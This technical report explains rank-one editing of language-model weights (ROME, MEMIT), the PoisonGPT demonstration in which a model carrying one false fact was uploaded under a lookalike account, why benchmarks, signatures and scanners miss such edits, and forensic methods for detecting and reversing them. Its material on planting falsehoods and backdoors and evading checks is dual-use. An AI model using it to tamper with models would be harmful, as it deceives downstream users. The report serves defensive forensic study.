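# Detecting, attributing and reversing rank-one edits in language model weights

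## How a rank-one edit changes a weight matrix

A rank-one edit changes one weight matrix of a language model so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. It can, for example, make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle without retraining. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, arranged in large rectangular tables called matrices. A short computation produces a second matrix with a very simple structure, and the edit adds it to one of the model's own.

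Developers use edits to correct outdated or mistaken answers with little compute. Someone can also use the same technique to plant a falsehood and then pass the model on to others. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists misinformation, bias and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) among the malicious uses. Anyone who receives such a model needs to detect the edit, trace what it changed and, if possible, reverse it.

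The best-known technique is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Most of the forensic methods rely on some feature of ROME's algebra.

### Facts, keys and values

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). A prompt states the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the object. An edit keeps s and r and replaces the original object o with an edited object o∗.

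A GPT-type model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first lengthens the token's vector, and the second returns it to its original length. ROME edits the second matrix, called the MLP output matrix and written W from now on.

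The choice of this matrix is based on an experiment that Meng and colleagues call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the correct answer. They then restored single internal states from the undisturbed run to see which ones brought the answer back. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

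On this account, W works as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject's name, and it identifies the subject. The value v = Wk is the output vector, which carries the information retrieved about that subject. One matrix can hold many such pairs because keys that point in different directions weight its columns differently.

In this report, keys and values are columns, and W multiplies the key from the left. Some papers use the transpose. Youssef and colleagues, for instance, write the key as a row and put the matrix to its right, so a row of their matrix is a column of W here. Transposing a matrix changes neither its rank nor its singular values, and results carry over once rows and columns are swapped.

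### The ROME update

Many changes to W would make the subject's key k∗ produce a new value v∗, but most would damage other facts. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and V the matrix of their values. To disturb the other facts as little as possible, ROME uses the new matrix W′ that minimises the squared error ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k∗ = v∗.

The appendix of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising under a constraint. If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constrained solution satisfies the same equation with one extra term, W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ, where Λ is a column vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. The condition W′k∗ = v∗ then fixes Λ, and the result is

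ΔW = (v∗ − Wk∗) k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The update matrix ΔW is the edited matrix W′ minus the original W. The first factor, v∗ − Wk∗, is a column vector called the residual. It is the value the editor wants minus the value the matrix returned before the edit. The factor k∗ᵀC⁻¹ is a row vector that depends on the subject, and the denominator k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is a number that sets the scale.

Multiplying the update by k∗ shows that the edited matrix W′ maps k∗ to v∗. The product k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves ΔWk∗ = v∗ − Wk∗. Hence W′k∗ = Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗.

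A column vector times a row vector is a rank-one matrix. Every column of ΔW is a multiple of the residual, and every row is a multiple of k∗ᵀC⁻¹. The edit may change all H × D entries of a matrix with H rows and D columns, but H + D numbers are enough to describe it. There is no reason to expect ordinary further training to produce a rank-one difference.

The matrix C records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 keys from all kinds of tokens, not only names. The scale of C does not matter because it cancels in the formula. C also does not depend on which fact is edited, so an inspector who has the base model can estimate it the same way.

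The method computes k∗ by averaging the key over a small set of texts that end with the subject's name, because the words before the name slightly affect the vector. It finds v∗ through a numerical search, at most 20 steps long in the published settings, for an output vector that makes the model predict o∗ after the prompt. A penalty in the search discourages changes to how the model completes "{subject} is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit that places it in Paris. The weights change only after the search, when the editor adds ΔW to W at one layer, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. The procedure takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

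### A three-by-three example

Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, but a 3×3 example is enough to show the arithmetic. Let C be the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula, and let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1. The subject's key is k∗ = (0, 0, 1), and the editor wants the value v∗ = (0, 10, 0).

Before the edit, Wk∗ = (0, 0, 1). The residual is (0, 10, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 10, −1), and the denominator is 1. Multiplying the residual as a column by k∗ as a row gives ΔW:

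```
    W               ΔW               W′

3   0   0       0   0    0       3   0    0
0   2   0   +   0   0   10   =   0   2   10
0   0   1       0   0   -1       0   0    0
```

The edited matrix sends (0, 0, 1) to (0, 10, 0), as intended. It still sends (1, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 0), since neither key overlaps with k∗. If a key does overlap with k∗, the edit adds part or all of the residual to its output. For example, the output for (0, 1, 1) changes from (0, 2, 1) to (0, 12, 0). In a language model, this shows up as bleedover, where an edit to one subject also changes the answers about similar ones.

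With a realistic C, the formula reduces such leaks. Suppose that k∗ is (0, 1, 1) and that C is diagonal with entries 1, 4 and 1, meaning that ordinary text uses the second direction heavily. The row part of the update, including the denominator, is then (0, 0.2, 0.8), whereas the identity matrix would give (0, 0.5, 0.5). An unrelated key (0, 1, 0) therefore receives a fifth of the residual instead of half. The rows of ΔW do not point along k∗, but multiplying them by C restores its direction, which is how an inspector with both sets of weights can recover the subject.

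An inspector who has both W and W′ can subtract W from W′ to get ΔW, then subtract ΔW from W′ to restore the model exactly. An inspector who has only W′ sees a matrix with one large entry and an empty row, and has to guess whether training could have produced it.

### Singular value decomposition

Much of that guessing relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece, or singular component, has an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. The piece multiplies the amount of an incoming vector that lies along the input direction by the singular value, and outputs the result along the output direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By custom, the pieces are listed from the largest singular value to the smallest.

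The matrix W in the example has singular values 3, 2 and 1, one for each diagonal entry. After the edit they are about 10.2, 3 and 0. The largest component of W′ has (0, 2, 10) as its middle row and zeros elsewhere. Its input direction, roughly (0, 0.20, 0.98), is close to the edited key. Because a strong edit can become the largest component of the matrix, one family of reversal methods deletes the largest components.

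The example also shows two limits of that idea. First, deleting the top component would remove both the 10 that the editor added and the 2, which was not part of the edit. Second, W′ no longer contains the value that W returned for k∗, (0, 0, 1), and no operation on W′ alone can recover it. The second limit is less severe in real models, because several layers contribute to the recall of a fact and an edit to one layer leaves the others unchanged.

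### Other editing methods

ROME is one of the locate-then-edit methods, which identify the layers thought to store a fact and then compute a change to their weights. Its successors differ from it in how many layers they edit and in the rank of the change.

r-ROME is a repair. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the original code used the averaged key in some places of the formula and the key of the bare prompt in others, which occasionally produced enormous updates that wrecked the model. r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, and the change remains a rank-one matrix in one layer.

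MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), inserts up to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Its update in each layer is ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where K now holds the keys of the edited facts and R their residuals. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rank of ΔW generally equals the number of edited facts, so editing one fact with MEMIT makes a rank-one change to each of several matrices.

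*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as imposing the new fact as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT includes it as one term in a least-squares objective and weighs it against the others. In the three-by-three example, the MEMIT formula gives exactly half of ROME's ΔW, so the value moves only halfway, to (0, 5, 0.5).

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) changes the same layers as MEMIT, with the same limit on rank, but adds a projection that confines the update to directions nearly orthogonal to the keys of preserved facts. Ideally, ΔW multiplied by any preserved key is zero. This protects the model's other knowledge and makes the edit less conspicuous among the large singular components.

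MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), instead trains small auxiliary networks that convert the gradient of an ordinary training step into an edit. The gradient is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token of the edit text, so the edit has low rank but seldom rank one. In GPT models, MEND changes both MLP matrices in each of the last three layers.

### CounterFact and zsRE

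Nearly all the experiments on these methods draw their facts from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records specifies one false statement about a real subject. For example, one record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record includes two rephrasings of the prompt, to test whether the edit survives a change of wording. It also includes ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which Ankara is correct, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, to test whether the edit has changed the model's answers about other subjects.

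The older dataset, zsRE (for zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with answers, rephrasings and an unrelated control question. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the zsRE records contain true facts. For example, one asks what year the Panzer 58 entered service and gives the correct answer, 1958. GPT-2 XL scored 22.2 percent on the zsRE statements before any edit, so some zsRE edits confirm an answer the model would have given anyway. CounterFact edits contradict what the model had learned, so they more closely resemble planted misinformation. This may also make them easier to find than subtle edits.

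Casual testing would miss a ROME edit, as the CounterFact results show. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited object was more probable than the original in nearly every case, and for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects, the correct object was still more probable 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. A tester who does not ask about the edited subject could therefore notice only that small decline. A tester can also miss the edit by asking for the subject instead of the object, because ROME changes what follows "The Space Needle is" but not what follows a prompt that describes the tower and asks for its name.

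### What an inspector asks and what an inspector holds

Someone inspecting a model wants to know whether anyone edited it, which layer they changed, the subject, relation and object of the edit, and whether the original behaviour can be restored. The answers are partly independent. For example, a method that weakens the largest components of a matrix may undo an edit without revealing what it was, and a classifier may flag a fact as edited without locating the layer.

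Reversal is harder when a model carries several edits and only some are unwelcome, since reversing all of them would also erase legitimate corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much reversal is possible. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes changes to the weights as difficult to revert without the original model. However, the reversal technique it tests applies to edits placed in the prompt, and Youssef and colleagues reverse many ROME edits using only the edited weights.

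What an inspector can achieve depends first of all on access, of which there are three main levels.

- **Base and edited weights.** The inspector has the model from before the edit as well as the suspect one, and can compute ΔW by subtraction. Sun and colleagues call this the white-box setting. They further assume that the investigator knows which editing method was at work, has C or an estimate of it, and has a list of candidate subjects and prompts that includes the true ones.
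- **Edited weights only.** The inspector can read and alter every number in the suspect model but has no original to compare it with and no information about the fact. Youssef and colleagues work under these conditions, which match the situation of someone who downloads a model of uncertain origin.
- **Outputs only.** The inspector can send prompts and observe answers, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. In the gray-box setting of Sun and colleagues these probabilities are available from both before and after the edit, which is more than an ordinary user of a chat window would have.

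At any of these levels, the inspector may also have a list of suspect facts and can test each one in turn. Otherwise, the search has to start from the weights, because the subject could be any name.

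## PoisonGPT: a model with one altered fact on a public hub

In 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded an edited language model called PoisonGPT to Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing model weights, to show how easily a falsified model could spread. PoisonGPT was a copy of GPT-J-6B, a model from the open-source research lab EleutherAI. The company had used ROME to change one fact, so that the model's output named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

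### The edit and the upload

*PoisonGPT*, the company's own account by Huynh and Hardouin, includes the request they gave to the ROME code. The subject was "first man who landed on the moon", the prompt continued with "was", and the new object was "Yuri Gagarin". The edit also worked on a reworded question about the first person to set foot on the moon. The model still answered other questions normally.

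Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the account name EleuterAI, which omits the "h" in EleutherAI. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, so the imitation depended on users overlooking the missing letter. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page did not mention the false fact. Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository.

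Hugging Face learned of the edit from Huynh and Hardouin, who write that the company disabled the repository because they had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. They had been in contact with the company beforehand but had not told it about the upload. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that deceptive content violated the site's policy. She agreed that current methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour, but pointed out that Mithril Security was advertising its own tool for certifying how a model was trained.

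The demonstration shows that an edited model could get onto the hub and stay there until its makers disclosed the edit. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would be deceived by one. Huynh thought that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that it was unlikely anyone had used it in a product.

### Why benchmarks miss a single edit

Huynh and Hardouin tested both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. They concluded that if a hub required a minimum score and the original passed, the edited model would pass too.

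ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landings, so the edited model could easily pass it. A factual benchmark would hardly have been better at detecting the edit. If one of 1,000 questions was about the first man on the moon, the edit would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points. A hub that has only the edited model could not detect this drop, because for a model that gets half the answers right, the choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.6 points. If no question was about the moon landing, the score might not change at all.

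A general benchmark is unlikely to reveal a ROME edit through its side effects, because performance on neighbouring subjects declines only slightly and the benchmark contains few questions about the neighbours of any one subject.

Checking facts one by one is slow as well. If an auditor knew that someone had edited one of CounterFact's 21,919 facts, testing 1,000 of them at random would give a 4.6 percent chance of including the edited one. The auditor would also have to recognise the planted falsehood among the many ordinary mistakes that language models make, and it looks like any of them.

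Benchmarks become more useful for detecting edits as the number of edits grows. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested edited models on ToxiGen and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With most editing methods, a few dozen edits weakened the models' safety. A benchmark may therefore expose someone who rewrites many facts, or whose single edit damages the whole model, but it is unlikely to expose one clean edit.

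### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If a downloaded model has the same hash as EleutherAI's original, the two files are identical. This check would have exposed PoisonGPT, provided that the user got the hash from EleutherAI, because a hash on the imitation page would have matched the edited file.

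Signatures address that weakness by tying the hashes to an identity. In the format that NVIDIA uses, a manifest lists the hash of every file in the model, and one digital signature covers the whole bundle. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks who signed it. Mithril Security could still have signed its model as EleuterAI, and the signature would have been valid. The software catches the missing "h" only if someone has specified the expected signer. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, includes the required IBM address in the verification command.

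Even a valid signature from the right publisher leaves several gaps.

- **Unofficial versions.** Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches, and whoever made the new version has to sign it. A mismatch with the original therefore cannot distinguish a planted fact from an honest improvement. Such versions are everywhere: Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling lineages of fine-tuned descendants.
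- **Dishonest publishers.** Someone who edits a model and signs it under their own name produces a perfectly good signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signed statement about a model as a claim by its signer. If the claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting that signer, but by then they have already used the model. The guide also notes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.
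- **Tampering before the signature.** Google (2025) makes its assurance conditional on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. An employee who edits the weights before the company signs them defeats the check, which is why CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible.

Compressed copies create another gap. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer bits and often comes from a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

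Reproducing a file this way shows that nobody tampered with the model during conversion, but not that the original weights were unedited. If someone applies a ROME edit to the full-precision weights and then quantises them correctly, an outsider who repeats the conversion gets the same edited file. Liu and Tsai also point out that a signature on the quantised copy proves only who made it.

### Signing in practice

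In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found that Hugging Face had no policy on signing and that its users signed individual changes to a repository, not complete models. Only 20.2 percent of those signatures were of good quality.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of its software for signing models, which works with models of any format and size. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explained that it was needed because nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended to train. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload,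 using the identity of the uploader's account. IBM signs its Granite models too, but still calls the feature experimental.

A signature protects against a substituted file only if someone checks it, and users have been slower to check signatures than some publishers have been to add them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that verification was still a manual step when operators download models onto the servers that run them.

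### What hub scanners look for

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It also uses scanners from outside security companies. One of these companies, Protect AI, reports in its update *4M Models Scanned* that it has scanned 4 million models.

These scanners look for executable code. Some model formats, notably Python's pickle format, can run commands on the user's computer when a program opens the file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that the tool from the security company JFrog extracts any code it finds in a model file and checks whether it is malicious. A ROME edit changes numbers in a matrix and adds no code, so a file edited to include a false claim about the moon landing is as harmless to the computer as the original.

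A newer kind of scanner runs the model and monitors what it does to the computer. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used one on 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three hubs between March and May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and another 105 when they continued scanning that hub until August. The true number is probably higher, since the scanner missed three of eight malicious models in a subset they checked with other tools. These counts cover only models with harmful code. The scanner cannot detect altered facts, because a model that answers "Yuri Gagarin" makes the same requests to the operating system as one that answers "Neil Armstrong".

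Some recent tools examine weights for other purposes. In February 2026 Microsoft published research towards a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. AI News reports that the scanner needs the weights and the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, and that it can flag a model but not repair it. A plain factual edit, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger, so a backdoor scanner might not find it. Cisco offers a toolkit that compares weights and other features to determine whether two models have a common origin. It could help an inspector identify the base model of a suspicious download, after which subtracting the base model's weights can expose the edit. Evidence of common origin is not enough to show whether a fact was changed, because an edited copy of GPT-J is still a descendant of GPT-J.

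### The case for treating editing as a serious risk

In *Position*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that model editing poses serious and largely overlooked safety risks. They say that the methods suit attackers, that researchers have already demonstrated malicious uses, that hubs let anyone republish a modified model without verification, and that the public and most institutions are unaware of the danger.

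The methods' appeal is mostly practical. Free software libraries include working code, and a ROME edit needs only one example, whereas fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands. Edits are also fast. MEMIT changes ten facts in a seven-billion-parameter model in almost 170 seconds, and MEND needs less than seven seconds once its auxiliary network is trained. Youssef and colleagues also cite experiments in which other researchers used editing to plant backdoors with as few as 15 poisoned samples, to weaken safety training and to spread false claims among groups of cooperating models. In one experiment, editing a single biased sentence into Llama 3 made it more biased in most of the other categories tested.

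Their example of an attack is more realistic than one that relies on a misspelled account name. A publisher fine-tunes a model to summarise news better, and it does, but the publisher also inserts a few political falsehoods. Since the weights are supposed to differ from those of the base model, a failed hash comparison raises no suspicion. Users who notice a wrong answer will probably attribute it to the usual unreliability of language models.

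In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. They reply that later versions of ROME avoid the collapses that some single edits caused, and that other types of editing seem to have fewer side effects. This is convincing for a handful of edits, but the safety losses in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* suggest that the objection is still partly right for dozens of edits.

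Another objection is that most people use commercial chatbots, whose developers control the weights. The reply is that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, that their writing reaches many other people, and that a company's own employees could tamper with its models. This reply explains how harm could spread but doesn't include an estimate of how many people an edited model would reach.

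Youssef and colleagues respond last to the objection that editing adds nothing new because unedited models already produce bias and misinformation. They answer that an attacker can choose the falsehood, and that methods which look for systematic patterns may overlook a single targeted change. The PoisonGPT result supports their answer, and so does the way benchmarks are scored, since one wrong answer barely changes an average over many questions.

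The paper recommends that hubs verify how publishers produced their models and reward those who disclose their edits. It also calls for methods that identify edits from the weights alone, so that users would not have to monitor every answer.

### Evidence of tampering outside demonstrations

The malicious uses in the position paper all come from research experiments. *PoisonGPT*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's catalogue of AI security cases, classifies the Mithril Security upload as an exercise. The malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face were real uploads, but they carried harmful code. None of these sources documents anyone covertly editing a fact in a model's weights and distributing the model to deceive its users.

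Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes how chatbots also absorb and repeat false claims that Russia, China and Iran have seeded online. Publishing web pages requires no access to the weights and can affect several chatbots at once, which may make weight editing less attractive for mass propaganda. Weight editing remains a plausible way to target the users of a particular downloaded model.

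The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that covert edits are rare. Hub scanners do not test for such edits, the edits barely change benchmark scores, and a user who sees the resulting false answer has little reason to report it as anything but a mistake.

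## Comparing the suspect model with its published base

An inspector's task is easiest when they can download the original model as well as the suspect one. Anyone examining PoisonGPT, for example, could have obtained the original, GPT-J, from EleutherAI. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where they differ and by how much, whereas comparing hashes shows only that the files differ.

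### What subtraction shows

The inspector subtracts each matrix of the base model from the matching matrix of the suspect model. The difference is zero for every matrix the editor left unchanged. After a ROME edit, the difference is nonzero for a single MLP output matrix, which identifies the edited layer. After a MEMIT edit, it is nonzero for the MLP output matrices of several neighbouring layers.

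The rank of the difference then gives the number of edits. For a batch of N facts edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Sun and colleagues prove that the rank is N if the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too. Because these vectors have thousands of entries, this is very likely unless N approaches their length.

Subtracting ΔW from the edited matrix undoes the edits exactly. The inspector could also switch to the base model, but that would discard any useful changes the publisher made to other layers.

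In practice, many models store their weights in 16 bits, so rounding affects ΔW. In the common bfloat16 format, rounding erases changes of less than about 0.2 percent to a weight and slightly alters larger ones. These rounding errors have no simple pattern, so the exact rank of ΔW would be far above one. The inspector should instead count the singular values that are clearly larger than the rest. Reversal is still exact, because the measured ΔW includes the rounding errors.

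Some editing methods also alter the update before applying it. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes two that start from a MEMIT update. RECT applies only the 40 percent of entries with the largest change relative to the original weight. This generally raises the rank, which can then no longer be used to count the edits. PRUNE shrinks any singular value that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix, which leaves the rank unchanged.

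### Telling an edit from ordinary training

A low-rank difference between the two models' weights is informative because ordinary training rarely produces one. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B before and after fine-tuning and found that almost all the differences had full or nearly full rank. Among the attention matrices it lists, the difference furthest from full rank was in Mistral, with a rank of about 2,300 out of 4,096.

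The number of changed weights is a poor guide to the rank of an update. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left 82 to 87 percent of the weights in one model unchanged. Yet across the models it covers, the rank of the updates was more than 99 percent of the maximum possible.

A high-rank difference proves very little. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) noted that full fine-tuning changes the singular values of a matrix much as faint random noise would. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured rank by counting the singular values above 1 percent of the largest. On this measure, a fine-tuning update reached 97 percent of full rank, while the difference between two randomly initialised copies of a model, which is pure noise, reached 99.6 percent. A rank-one difference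 in a single MLP output matrix is therefore strong evidence of an edit, but a full-rank difference does not rule one out, because later training could be hiding it.

Low-rank differences can also have innocent causes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a trained low-rank matrix to each of many weight matrices. The resulting differences usually have ranks well above one and span the whole model, whereas an edit affects a few layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single fact can produce a change of fairly low rank. In a small model trained on synthetic data, *Behemoth* (2026) found that fewer than 40 of 256 components accounted for 95 percent of such a change. The rank indicates the number of edits only when the editor used a method like ROME or MEMIT.

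### Recovering the subject

An inspector cannot tell from the position and rank of ΔW which fact changed. Sun and colleagues developed KSTER to recover that fact. They present it as an attack on developers who edit private information out of a model and release both versions, because it reveals what the edit was meant to hide. They say auditors could also use it to check whether an edit did what its maker claimed.

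The method relies on the ROME formula. Multiplying ΔW on the right by C cancels the C⁻¹ in the numerator and, with r∗ standing for the residual, leaves

ΔW·C = r∗k∗ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The denominator is a scalar, so every row of ΔW·C is a multiple of k∗ᵀ. The inspector does not learn the key's length, but its direction is enough to identify the subject.

In the three-by-three example, an inspector who skipped the multiplication by C would choose the wrong subject. With k∗ = (0, 1, 1) and a diagonal C with entries 1, 4 and 1, the rows of ΔW are multiples of (0, 0.2, 0.8). Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, and this vector has a similarity of 0.86 to the true key and 0.97 to a different key, (0, 0, 1). Multiplying by C gives (0, 0.8, 0.8), which has a similarity of 1 to the true key and 0.71 to the other.

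For MEMIT, the inverse contains C + KKᵀ, so multiplying by C does not cancel it directly. Sun and colleagues rewrite the formula using the Woodbury identity, a standard rule for inverting a matrix plus a low-rank correction. A shorter route to the same result starts from an equation that is easy to check by multiplying out both sides:

(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)Kᵀ = KᵀC⁻¹(C + KKᵀ).

Multiplying by the inverse of the left bracket from the left, and by the inverse of the right bracket from the right, gives

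Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹.

The left side is the part of the MEMIT update that follows R. Substituting the right side and multiplying by C gives

ΔW·C = R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ.

Each row is now a mixture of all the edited subjects' keys. The inspector can recover the N-dimensional space these keys span but not the individual keys, so the next step is to test candidate names against that space.

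Singular value decomposition of ΔW·C supplies N input directions that span the space, and these form the columns of a matrix V. For each candidate, the inspector runs the base model on a stock sentence, such as one about the person's mother tongue, and records the key k at the last token of the name. The key comes from the shallowest edited layer, since no edit has altered the vectors that reach it. The candidate's score is

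ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖,

which is the length of the key's projection onto the space, divided by the length of the key. A score of 1 means that the key lies entirely inside the space. KSTER names the N highest-scoring candidates as the edited subjects. For a single ROME edit, the score is simply the absolute cosine similarity from the example.

The stock sentence does not have to resemble the one the editor used, because the key depends mainly on the name. Sun and colleagues put ten famous people into ten different sentences and found that each person's vectors were very similar across the sentences. In batches of 100 edits, at least 93 percent of subjects were found with each of five stock sentences.

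AlphaEdit's update contains a projection matrix instead of C⁻¹, so the inspector applies that projection to each candidate's key and compares the result directly with the rows of ΔW.

### Recovering the prompt and the answers

KSTER finds the relation by comparing the entropy of the two models' predictions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. Editing tends to make a model unusually confident in the new answer, so entropy should fall most for the prompt that the editor used.

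For each recovered subject, the inspector tries every prompt on a list and calculates

score = (H_base − H_edited) / (H_edited + 10⁻⁹),

where H_base and H_edited are the entropies of the two models' predictions. The small constant prevents division by zero. Dividing by the entropy after the edit favours prompts that the edited model completes with near certainty. If entropy falls from 3 to 0.1 the score is 29, but if it falls from 3 to 1.5 the score is only 1. Once the inspector has the subject and the prompt, the base model supplies the original object and the edited model the edited one.

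### How well it works

Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They drew the edited facts from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE and used those records' subjects as the candidates. The prompt list had 1,000 entries. They applied ROME to one fact at a time, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit to batches of 10, 50 or 100 facts.

With ROME, the method identified the correct subject every time, but the evidence is limited because each result comes from five runs with one edit each. The true prompt ranked in the top 20 in every CounterFact run, but it ranked first in only one to three of the five runs per model.

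The batch experiments give more reliable figures, which the table lists in percent for batches of 100 MEMIT edits. The "outputs only" column shows results for a simpler method that does not use the weights.

| Dataset and model | Subjects, from weights | Subjects, outputs only | True prompt ranked first | True prompt in top 20 | Original answer in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 50 | 99 | 78 |
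| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 99 | 68 | 51 | 94 | 74 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 94 | 59 | 47 | 97 | 81 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 99 | 92 | 32 | 83 | 62 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 99 | 69 | 33 | 76 | 42 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 98 | 58 | 8 | 55 | 65 |

For Llama3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, Sun and colleagues highlight a subject recall of over 99 percent and a semantic similarity of 88 percent. The second figure is the average similarity between the true prompt and the five highest-ranked candidates, as judged by a model that converts sentences into vectors, not the share of prompts recovered. Similarity can be high even when the method rarely finds the exact prompt. For Qwen2.5 on zsRE, it was 78 percent, although the true prompt came first only 8 percent of the time. The subject results are much stronger than the prompt results.

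Longer candidate lists had little effect on subject recovery. When Sun and colleagues expanded the list from 2,000 names to 10 million, using names from the film database IMDb, recall on CounterFact with Llama 3 fell from 99 to 96 percent. Expanding the prompt list to 10,000 also usually had little effect, although for Qwen2.5 on zsRE the share of true prompts in the top 20 fell from 63 to 52 percent.

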